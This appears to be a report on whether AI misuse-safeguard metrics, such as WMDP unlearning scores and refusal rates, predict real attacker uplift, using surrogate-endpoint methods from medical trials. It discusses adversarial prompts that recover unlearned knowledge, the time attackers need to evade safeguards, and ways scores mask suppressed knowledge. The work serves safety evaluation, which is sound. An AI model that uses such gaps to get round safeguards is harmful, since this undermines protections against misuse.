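The ovarian cancer data came from only four trials, so most of the data points were hospitals. The trial-level R-squared was 0.94 and the individual-level R-squared was 0.89. In the eye disease trial, the corresponding values were 0.69 and 0.48. Vision at six months was therefore not a good enough surrogate for the true endpoint, vision at twelve months, even though both were measured with the same eye chart.

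A surrogate can perform well at the individual level but badly at the trial level. The disappearance of breast tumours, for example, helps predict which patients will live longer, but its trial-level association with survival is weak. Alonso and colleagues note that the opposite can also happen.

No particular R-squared makes a surrogate acceptable, and a high one based on a few trials can be misleading. Molenberghs and colleagues analysed five trials of schizophrenia drugs. The trial-level R-squared was 0.96 when each trial was a point, and 0.59 when the same patients were grouped by the 176 investigators who treated them. Neither figure is very reliable, since five points can easily lie close to a line by chance and many of the investigators treated only a few patients.

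### A worked example from colorectal cancer

*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) analysed data from 3,089 patients with advanced colorectal cancer in ten randomised trials. Here S is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies, and T is overall survival. The paper measured treatment effects with hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events happen in the two groups. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for death means patients on the new treatment died at a 20 percent lower rate than patients in the other group.

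Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, lists the effects in each trial on a logarithmic scale. Converted to hazard ratios, they are:

| Patients | Progression or death | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 422 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 271 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 185 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 206 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 489 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 490 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 309 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
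| 434 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 135 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

Across patients, the two survival times had a rank correlation of 0.82. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a patient who dies before the cancer progresses has the same value for both.

Across trials the correlation between the two effects was 0.99, for an R-squared of about 0.98. The fitted line was

ln(hazard ratio for death) = 0.03 + 0.81 × ln(hazard ratio for progression or death).

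This predicts that if a treatment reduces the hazard of progression or death by 25 percent, it will reduce the hazard of death by about 18 percent.

However, much of this depends on the trial in the top row, which had only 148 patients and a very large effect on both endpoints. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.74 and the R-squared to about 0.55. Buyse and colleagues looked for a fault in that trial that would justify excluding it and found none. When they fitted the line with a method that limits the influence of extreme trials, the same 25 percent reduction predicted only about 9 percent fewer deaths per unit of time, half as much as before.

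A better test is whether the line predicts the results of trials that were not used to fit it. *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2007) applied this test to three further trials with 1,263 patients. These trials added irinotecan or oxaliplatin to treatment, which none of the original ten had tested, and the effects on survival all fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals. That is encouraging, although a wide interval can contain the observed effect even when the prediction is inaccurate.

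Adding trials does not always give a precise estimate of the trial-level correlation. In stomach cancer, Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) pooled 37 trials with 10,912 patients and estimated it at 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.00.

Every hazard ratio in the table is also an estimate with its own error. Both columns come from the same patients, so a group that happens to be healthier than average looks better in both. In these ten trials, the correlation between the errors in the two effects ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Burzykowski warns that when the true endpoint is rare, the correlation across trials may reflect these shared errors more than any real relationship, unless the analyst corrects for them.

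### The surrogate threshold effect

Someone planning a trial needs to know how large an effect on S would be convincing evidence of an effect on T, which R-squared does not show. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure for this purpose. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on S for which the 95 percent prediction interval for the effect on T excludes zero. On a graph of the trials, it is the effect on S at which the edge of the prediction band around the fitted line crosses the line for zero effect on T.

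In the colorectal trials, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.86 for progression or death, or 0.77 without the influential trial. Seven of the ten trials had hazard ratios below 0.86. Four were clearly below 0.77, and a fifth was almost exactly 0.77.

Those counts are generous because the thresholds are calculated as if a new trial measured its effect on S without error. To allow for error, Buyse and colleagues would require the whole confidence interval for that effect to lie beyond the threshold. Only two of the ten trials meet this requirement at 0.86.

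Molenberghs and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a prediction into three parts. The new trial gives an imprecise estimate of the treatment's effect on S, the earlier trials give an imprecise estimate of the line, and the true effects of treatments are scattered around the line. A larger new trial reduces only the uncertainty about the effect on S. A developer who runs a benchmark with ten times as many questions likewise measures the change in score more precisely without learning more about what that change means for misuse.

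### What causal approaches add

The methods described so far measure associations. Mediation analysis aims to estimate how much of the treatment's effect on T passes through S. It splits the total effect into an indirect part, which works by changing S, and a direct part, which would remain if the treatment were applied but S did not change. This resembles the proportion explained but defines each part more clearly.

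Mediation analysis requires a strong assumption, that the analyst has measured well everything that influences both the surrogate S and the true endpoint T. Randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable, but nobody assigns people their values of S at random. When S is a measure of refusals, for example, users' skill influences both S and T. If the analyst doesn't account for skill, they can attribute an effect to the surrogate that it doesn't have.

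*SurroPilot* (2026) adds that most existing mediation methods assume the surrogate works equally well for everyone, which seems unlikely for a safeguard used against both novices and experts. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) combines mediation with the two-stage method, so analysts can study the pathway and the differences between trials at the same time.

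Principal stratification groups people by the two values of S they would have, one under each treatment. For a safeguard, some people would get refusals from both versions of the model, some from neither, and some only from the modified version. If the modification protects through refusals, it should reduce success among people refused only by the modified version and make no difference to the rest.

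Each person uses only one version, so researchers never observe both values for the same person. They have to rely on assumptions they cannot test with the data. A model is unidentifiable, the term used in the title of *A Reflection on the Impact of Misspecifying Unidentifiable Causal Inference Models* (2024), when different forms of it fit the same data equally well.

AI researchers may have a small advantage here because they can send a participant's recorded requests to the other version of the model and see whether it refuses them. This works best for the first request, since a different answer to it would have changed the requests that followed.

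### The same symbols for AI safeguards

For AI, the symbols translate as follows:

| Symbol | Medicine | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The treatment | The removal method |
| S | The surrogate | The change in the unlearning or refusal score |
| T | The true endpoint | The change in what people achieve |
| One trial | A treated group and a control group | An original model paired with its modified version, both tested on people |

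S and T here are changes, so they correspond to α and β in the two-stage method. Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model and its score on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark falls from 70 to 40. Researchers then randomly assign 200 people to attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with either the original model or the unlearned one. The success rate is 35 percent with the original and 25 percent with the unlearned model. The whole experiment gives one point on the graph, where S is −30 and T is −10 percentage points.

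A single pair of model versions is even less informative than a single trial in medicine. Each patient has their own cholesterol level, but everyone who uses the same model version has the same benchmark score. Knowing the score is therefore equivalent to knowing which version a person used, so researchers cannot adjust for one while studying the other. As a result, they can calculate neither full capture nor the proportion explained.

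Refusals are a partial exception, because researchers can count how many of each participant's own requests the model refuses. But developers publish the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, which is a different measure. The case for using published scores as a surrogate therefore has to rest on the trial-level association.

Estimating that association takes several kinds of data:

- **Many pairs of models.** Ten trials with 3,089 patients left the colorectal result dependent on one small trial, so three or four pairs would show very little.
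- **Random assignment.** Within each pair, chance must decide who gets the original and who gets the modified version, and both groups need the same tasks and the same access to other tools.
- **A range of effects.** Buyse and colleagues recommend trials of several treatments that differ in how well they work. They mention two earlier trials of interferon in colorectal cancer, where the drug had no overall effect on either endpoint and the effects at different sites were barely correlated. A collection of safeguards that all fail, or all work equally well, would be similarly uninformative.
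- **Each kind of removal method.** Pairs that test refusal training cannot validate an unlearning score.
- **Enough successes with the original model.** If hardly anyone succeeds with the original, there is no room for a safeguard to reduce success.

Rare successes cause a further problem, which differs from the one in medicine. A benchmark score comes from a separate test, so its errors are unrelated to which people joined the trial. Noise in the participants' results would therefore pull the correlation towards zero, which could make a useful metric look worthless.

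Testing people with many different unaltered models would be much cheaper, but it can validate a benchmark only as a hazard test. In the two-stage method, it gives the correlation between the starting levels μS and μT, whereas a removal metric requires the correlation between the effects α and β. The method estimates these separately, and one can be perfect while the other is zero, as in this invented example:

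| Model | Original score | Success with original | Score after unlearning | Success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 25 | 9% |
| B | 55 | 20% | 25 | 20% |
| C | 70 | 30% | 25 | 29% |

Among the three original models, score predicts success perfectly, and the line through them predicts that nobody will succeed with a model that scores 25. Unlearning lowers all three scores to 25, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, yet people do almost as well as before. Scores fall by 15, 30 and 45 points while success falls by 1, 0 and 1, so the correlation between the two falls is zero. Testing another hundred unaltered models would not reveal this lack of correlation.

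## Defining the misuse outcome a metric must predict

To measure what people who intend harm manage to do, or a safe proxy for it, researchers first have to specify who those people are, what they are attempting, how much time they have, what other help they can get, and what counts as success.

The word "uplift" has several meanings, and a metric that predicts one may not predict the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for help to bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, with no human participants.

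### Actor, task, time and success

These choices are easier to make with a threat model, a short account of who might attack, why, and with what resources. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that the outcome measure should follow from the threat model. For an unskilled loner who wants to cause a public disturbance, the measure could be whether participants finish a protocol in a fixed time with limited, low-quality supplies. For someone who wants to poison particular people, a better measure is how much of a harmless stand-in for a toxin participants can produce.

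The choice of actor can change the answer greatly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, imagines a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work and attack planning, and estimates what share of each of three groups could make a virus in a laboratory with its help. The last column of the table below is derived from the other three.

| Group | People | Able without this AI | Able with it | Extra people able |
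|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 30,000 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 1.8 million |

A trial that recruited only biologists would find the largest gain in percentage points but miss nearly all of the extra people. Righetti assumes that biologists are five times as likely as AI-assisted graduates to try in a given year (0.3 per million compared with 0.06), which reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. Groups are even harder to represent, because a team can pair a biologist with someone skilled at bypassing safeguards.

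Time matters because many safeguards work by slowing people down. A safeguard that takes a week to evade will look perfect in a five-hour test like Reflection AI's, but weak to someone prepared to spend a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

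A study can score success as pass or fail, or as a grade. In Reflection AI's trial, one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, so that group would have had one success with a pass mark of 50 and none with a pass mark of 60. Researchers therefore need to set the pass mark before they see the scores. Grades avoid this problem but can hide a bottleneck. Suppose people always complete four of a task's five steps but complete the fifth only 5 percent of the time. If a model raises that to 10 percent, twice as many people finish the task, but the average grade rises only from 81 to 82 percent.

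### Expected harm

The usual way to connect such a result with danger is to write

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity,

where attempts are counted over some period, such as a year, and severity is the average damage from a successful attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split attempts further, into the number of actors and how often each one tries. They complain that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, which is a source of risk, and none for the risk itself.

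The product has to be calculated separately for each kind of actor and the results added, because multiplying overall averages gives the wrong total when the people who try most often are also the most skilled.

In Righetti's estimates, the imagined AI raises the chance of success and doubles the share of graduates and others who try. Together these changes raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five successful forecasters, gave a median of 8,000. If AI also helped people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000. A trial that asked participants to reproduce a known virus could not detect that danger.

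The effect seems to be spread just as widely in cyber misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that AI increased the risk in seven. All four of Murray and colleagues' factors contributed, and none stood out. These are model estimates rather than counts of attacks, so they are better evidence of which factors to watch than of how large each factor's effect is.

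Different safeguards could act on different factors:

| Safeguard | Attempts | Chance of success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and data filtering | Little direct effect | Lower, if attackers need the erased knowledge and cannot easily get it elsewhere | Lower, if that knowledge would have made an attack worse |
| Refusals and classifiers | Lower, if people give up | Lower, mainly by costing attackers time | Lower, if they block help with the worst attacks most reliably |
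| Monitoring and account bans | Lower, if people fear exposure | Lower, if the developer stops a project partway | Little direct effect |

A trial with volunteers measures only the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a safeguard halves that chance and nothing else changes, expected harm falls by half. If it also deters a third of would-be attackers, expected harm falls by two-thirds, and the trial understates the benefit. The trial overstates the benefit if attackers respond by trying more often.

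Clymer and colleagues build time into the equation. They write the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. The integral is simply the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Testers paid to defeat the safeguards then measure how much time evasion takes, and the model subtracts that time from what attackers have left for the project.

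Suppose an attacker's chance of success with an unsafeguarded model grows by 1 percentage point a week, and that half of attackers give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Their average chance is 20 percent. If evading the safeguards takes five weeks in total, the chance of success halves from 10 to 5 percent for those who give up after 10 weeks, but falls only from 30 to 25 percent for the others. The average is then 15 percent.

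This is one of the few proposals that turns refusal test results into an estimate of harm. The estimate depends heavily on f(t), which comes from experts' guesses about how determined attackers are, and it holds the number of attempts fixed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and suggest choosing values that overstate the risk. Measures outside the model, such as hardening critical infrastructure, affect other terms in their equation by reducing the damage from a successful attempt or the chance of success with or without AI.

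### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Write C for the success rate with the comparator alone and M for the success rate when people also have the model. Then

uplift as a difference = M − C,

uplift as a ratio, U = M / C.

The difference, M − C, fits directly into the harm equation. If the model changes neither attempts nor severity, the extra harm is attempts × severity × (M − C). Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which is easier to compare across tasks.

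If none of the 10 people in the comparator group succeeds, U is infinite whether 1 of 10 people succeeds with the model or all 10 do. One lucky success in the comparator group would change U to 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Treating an infinite U as a sign of a new capability makes sense when people truly cannot do the task unaided, but a small trial can't show whether that is true or whether nobody happened to succeed this time. An infinite value also can't be averaged or used in a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores.

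When success cannot exceed 100 percent, the ratio U cannot exceed 1 / C. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out a possible consequence for Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon. The group with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125 percent. If scores were capped at 100 percent, U could not exceed 4, and no model could have crossed the threshold, however dangerous it was.

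Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so the threshold may have been reachable. The company also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg guess is the gain divided by the score with the model. If so, it is the same threshold in another form, since (125 − 25) / 125 is 0.8. If scores were capped at 100, the maximum would be 0.75. The threshold did not decide whether Anthropic activated stronger protections. The company did so because it could not rule the risk out, and Ho and Berg think this was largely right.

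A difference also has a ceiling, which is 100 percent minus C. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Most volunteers without AI succeeded, with some help from staff when they got stuck, so there was little room for a model to raise the success rate. A harder task would address this, whichever measure researchers use.

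The ratio has another weakness when success is a grade, because it depends on where zero is set on the marking scale. If scores rise from 25 to 50, U is 2. If 20 points in each score were for steps that everyone gets right, and the markers drop them, the same plans score 5 and 30, so U is 6 even though the difference is still 25 points.

The difference between two success rates can make a serious change look trivial when success is rare. In Righetti's third group, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but this is a tenfold rise and amounts to 1.8 million people. The best practice is to publish both success rates so that readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

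### The proportion of uplift removed

To judge a safeguard, researchers need a third success rate. Write M₀ for success with the unsafeguarded model, M₁ for success with the safeguarded one, and C for the comparator as before. Then

proportion of uplift removed = 1 − (M₁ − C) / (M₀ − C).

Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 30 percent when they also have the unsafeguarded model, and 14 percent when they have the safeguarded one instead. The safeguard reduces the model's uplift from 20 percentage points to 4, or by 80 percent. The overall success rate falls by only about half, from 30 to 14 percent, because it includes the 10 percent who would succeed without the model.

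A value of 1 means the safeguarded model helps people no more than the comparator does. The value exceeds 1 if people do worse with the safeguarded model than with the comparator, perhaps because they waste time on the model. It falls below 0 if the safeguard makes the model more useful to them. The value does not depend on the grading scale's units or zero point, because both cancel out.

The proportion removed shares a weakness with the proportion explained, because both divide by a difference that may be small. With 100 people in each group of the example, the 4 points of remaining uplift would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to 13. Even if researchers knew the original uplift was exactly 20 points, the interval for the proportion removed would run from about 35 to 125 percent. If the unsafeguarded model gives no uplift, a safeguard has nothing to remove and the proportion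 is undefined.

The formula also works for measures of risk other than success rates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The baseline median was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and was 0.4 percent if strong precautions were also in place. By the formula, the precautions remove about 89 percent of the increase. This figure is an expert guess about the combined effect of all the precautions, which included legally required screening of synthetic DNA orders as well as protection against jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), so it can't be used as an estimate for model safeguards alone.

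### Choosing the comparator

Every one of these measures contains C, and researchers choose C. Suppose they run the same invented trial three times, and in each run everybody has the resources in the first column:

| Everyone has | Nothing more (C) | Plus safeguarded model (M₁) | Plus unsafeguarded model (M₀) | Uplift without safeguard | U without safeguard | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
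| The internet | 10% | 14% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | 80% |
| The internet and an older model | 18% | 20% | 31% | 13 points | 1.7 | 85% |
| The internet and a current open-weight model | 28% | 28% | 32% | 4 points | 1.1 | 100% |

The unsafeguarded model's uplift shrinks from 20 points to 4 as the alternatives improve, although the model itself never changes. The proportion of that uplift removed by the safeguard rises to 100 percent, while the safeguard's effect on people's success falls from 16 points to 4. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its safeguard had removed all of the model's uplift over open-weight alternatives when it had barely changed what attackers could do. Any claim about the proportion removed should also give the number of points removed.

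All three groups must also have the same resources. If researchers took M₁ and M₀ from the first row and C from the last, they would calculate that the safeguard had removed 800 percent of the uplift.

**The internet without AI** is the right baseline for measuring AI's total effect on what attackers can do, which a government needs to know to plan its defences. It also reveals gradual increases. If ten successive models each add 3 points to novices' success rate, every release passes a test that allows 5 points over the previous model, but novices end up 30 points more successful than they were without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers' practice with that of mature safety-critical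 industries, which judge risk against a stable baseline.

A comparator group with internet access is becoming hard to keep free of AI, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that AI writes some of the pages they find. People in the group may also use a chatbot at home. Researchers can block some sites, but then they are comparing against a restricted internet that no real attacker uses.

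**An older model** can be the developer's previous release or a fixed reference, such as the models available in 2023. Comparing against the previous release shows what has changed since the last decision, but that reference moves forward with each release and so allows the same gradual increase. A fixed open-weight model avoids this because researchers can keep its files and run it unchanged for years. That also makes it a steadier reference than the internet, although the comparison becomes less relevant as attackers get better tools.

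Comparing a new model with a current open-weight model shows the marginal effect of its release, meaning the difference it makes to a world that already has other open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging open models by how much they add to the risk from closed models or from existing technology such as web search. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar approach in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which treats marginal risk as heightened only when a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. OpenAI gave such comparisons extra weight for its own open-weight release, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

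The alternatives to a given model are often nearly as capable. On a test of practical biology knowledge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The test was of models in 2025 and involved no human participants, but it suggests that a closed model might add little for someone who already has an open one.

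The argument for this comparator depends on attackers using the alternative. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions for this: attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. They doubt all three, especially the last, since two models may have complementary strengths. A trial that gives participants an open-weight model already installed and running meets the first two conditions by design. Novices who had to find and set up a model themselves might do no better than with the internet alone. Field records are needed to show how often real attackers switch.

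Marginal comparisons can also excuse every contributor to a harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, yet together the mines caused it. Similarly, one developer's safeguards may achieve little while rivals have none, although safeguards at every developer might achieve a great deal. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to rivals' models in some form. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this did not meaningfully raise overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remained more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments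 related to competitors.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models as one input but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on them. A provider can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but an open-weight model stays permanently among the models used for comparison. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise presents marginal risk as a useful approach but warns that small increases in risk add up.

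A developer's claim that a safeguard has reduced misuse is about attackers who have today's alternatives, so testing it requires a comparison with the current open-weight model. The internet group is still worth including because it shows whether the safeguard would matter if open-weight models were equally well protected. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

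## Checking what unlearning scores measure

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers who develop unlearning methods usually test the altered model with questions instead. *K-Bench* (2026) names three benchmarks that dominate this work. The only one about hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which the Center for AI Safety released in 2024.

### The WMDP benchmark

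WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants first described how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions the attacker might face. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could itself be dangerous, so the writers aimed for questions that fall between textbook facts and working instructions. The Center for AI Safety describes the questions as precursors, neighbours or components of the knowledge it really wants to remove. The writers dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each question in biology and chemistry, which raised most of the concern. Finally, outside lawyers helped check the set against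 US export controls.

Some of the remaining questions have little to do with weapons. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question about which animal "the study" used to assess chronic kidney failure. The question does not identify the study.

WMDP is therefore a proxy for knowledge that it deliberately leaves out. The Center for AI Safety tested this proxy with 122 biology questions it had withheld as too sensitive. A small open-weight model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions in place of the withheld ones, at least for that model and method. The WMDP paper also cites the result as evidence that low-scoring models are "less capable for malicious use", which two sets of multiple-choice questions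 cannot establish.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later studies often use as a standard method. Like circuit breaking, it scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. It works as follows:

1. Collect the forget text and the retain text. For biology, the forget text was the research papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, it was material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain text came from Wikipedia. The WMDP questions themselves played no part in the training.
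2. Choose one layer of the model, and keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. Pick a random direction, u, and keep it fixed throughout.
4. Run forget text through the model and push the chosen layer's activations towards c × u, where the number c sets how large they become.
5. Run retain text through the model and pull the activations back towards those of the frozen copy.
6. Repeat, adjusting only the chosen layer and the two before it, and alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

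Steps 4 and 5 each have a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Write h(t) for the activations that token t produces in the model under training, and h₀(t) for those in the frozen copy. Then

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c u‖² over the forget text,

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain text,

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The double bars measure the distance between two sets of activations, and α sets the weight on the retain text. If training succeeds, all hazardous text produces nearly the same meaningless activations, which give the later layers little usable information.

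The 2024 results, in percent, were:

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The last column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Three earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving its biology score at 43 percent or higher and lowering its MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points. RMU's losses were in subjects closer to the targeted knowledge, with large drops in introductory virology and computer security. The Center for AI Safety did not try to unlearn chemistry because it was unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

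These scores are now out of date, but several 2026 papers still experiment on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Those papers' findings may not carry over to today's largest models.

### What a score of 25 percent can mean

A fall in a model's score to the 25 percent expected from guessing has at least three possible explanations. The model may have lost the knowledge, it may still have the knowledge but no longer express it, or the unlearning training may have damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject.

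Suppressing knowledge without removing it can bring a score down to nearly 25 percent. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that reduced Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent by redirecting activations while the model is answering. The method doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, so the knowledge is still there. The MMLU score fell by less than a point.

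*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* contains an example of the third explanation. After RMU training to remove cybersecurity knowledge, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 60.1 to 23.0 percent, so it was doing no better than guessing on general knowledge. It was also doing no better than guessing on the WMDP questions, where it scored 26.6 percent, and several attempts to recover the knowledge did not raise that score. Taken alone, the WMDP results would suggest perfect unlearning.

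A model that is ignorant of biology should often score above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On these, the models trained on filtered data scored between 34 and 37 percent, compared with 43 percent for the unfiltered model. The filtered data contained very little of the relevant material, so for models of that kind, about 35 percent is a better estimate than 25 percent of the score without that knowledge. A much lower score after unlearning suggests that the process affected more than the model's knowledge of the material.

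Five further checks help to separate the explanations. The table shows what to expect from each, although a real model may show a mixture.

| Check | Knowledge gone | Knowledge suppressed | Format broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other question formats | Poor in all of them | Better in some | Better in some |
| Related knowledge outside the forget set | Also poor | Often better | Poor in the broken format |
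| Further training | Knowledge returns slowly | Returns quickly | Returns quickly |
| Same facts supplied in the prompt | Model uses them | Model may still fail | Model may still fail |
| General ability | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Poor in the broken format |

### Other question formats

A researcher can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability, comparing the likelihoods of the four answers' wording, or having the model write an answer freely. Feng and colleagues show that the choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion. They tested an unlearned model with an adversarial prompt, a string of text tuned by a computer search to draw out unlearned knowledge. The model got 53.9 percent of the biology questions right when scored by letter, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer.

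The ranking of methods changed too. Feng and colleagues compared RMU with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make the forget text less likely. They searched for short prompts that would draw out the right answer. When models answered by letter, the search succeeded slightly less often with either method than with the original model. When models answered in free text, it succeeded less often with RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but tended to succeed more often with NPO.

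O'Brien and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared circuit breaking with data filtering. They used multiple-choice questions and a cloze format, which scores each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. Circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering gave lower scores on the cloze questions, where the filtered models were close to chance at 24 to 27 percent.

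Feng and colleagues conclude that evaluators should anticipate how people will use the model, a principle they call downstream task awareness, and they recommend publishing results for every format side by side. For misuse, free-form answers deserve the most weight, because someone seeking help with a project asks for explanations and instructions without supplying a list of options. The adversarial prompt recovered very little in free-form answers, so a multiple-choice test answered by letter can make unlearning look less effective than it is, as well as more effective.

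### Related knowledge outside the forget set

A model may fail on the exact material it was trained to forget and still know the subject. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found high error rates on the questions used for unlearning but far lower ones on a separate set of reworded questions. It also found more forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones.

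*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the metrics would detect such a gap, starting with a fantasy novel and its fan fiction. After a model had unlearned the novel, a standard metric rated fan-fiction sentences as less forgotten the more their internal representations differed from the novel's.

They then automated the test with a program that repeatedly rewrites sentences from a forget set and keeps those that meet two conditions. First, training a model on the forget set must make the new sentence more likely, which indicates that the sentence contains something the model can learn from that set. Second, the model's internal representation of the new sentence must be far from its representations of the original sentences. A hundred such sentences are enough for a test.

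Jia and colleagues applied RMU and NPO to three models and three forget sets: toxic online comments, WMDP's biology text and the novel. They scored the resulting 18 unlearned models with seven metrics. They called a metric inconsistent if its average on the new sentences differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of the 126 combinations of model and metric (61.1 percent), and no metric was consistent across all 18 models.

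There were 38 inconsistencies out of 42 for the novel, but only 17 out of 42 for the toxic comments and 22 out of 42 for the biology text. Usually the new sentences looked less forgotten than the originals, but in 7 of the 22 biology cases they looked more forgotten. The program selects sentences that are likely to produce inconsistencies, so 61.1 percent is not an estimate of how often metrics mislead on ordinary text. None of the seven metrics measured accuracy on questions, and most were based on the probability the model assigns to a sentence, so the study is only indirect evidence about WMDP scores.

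*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) warns that a model may rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless facts it still has. Testing related knowledge one fact at a time would not reveal this. A test would have to set whole tasks that require the model to combine the facts.

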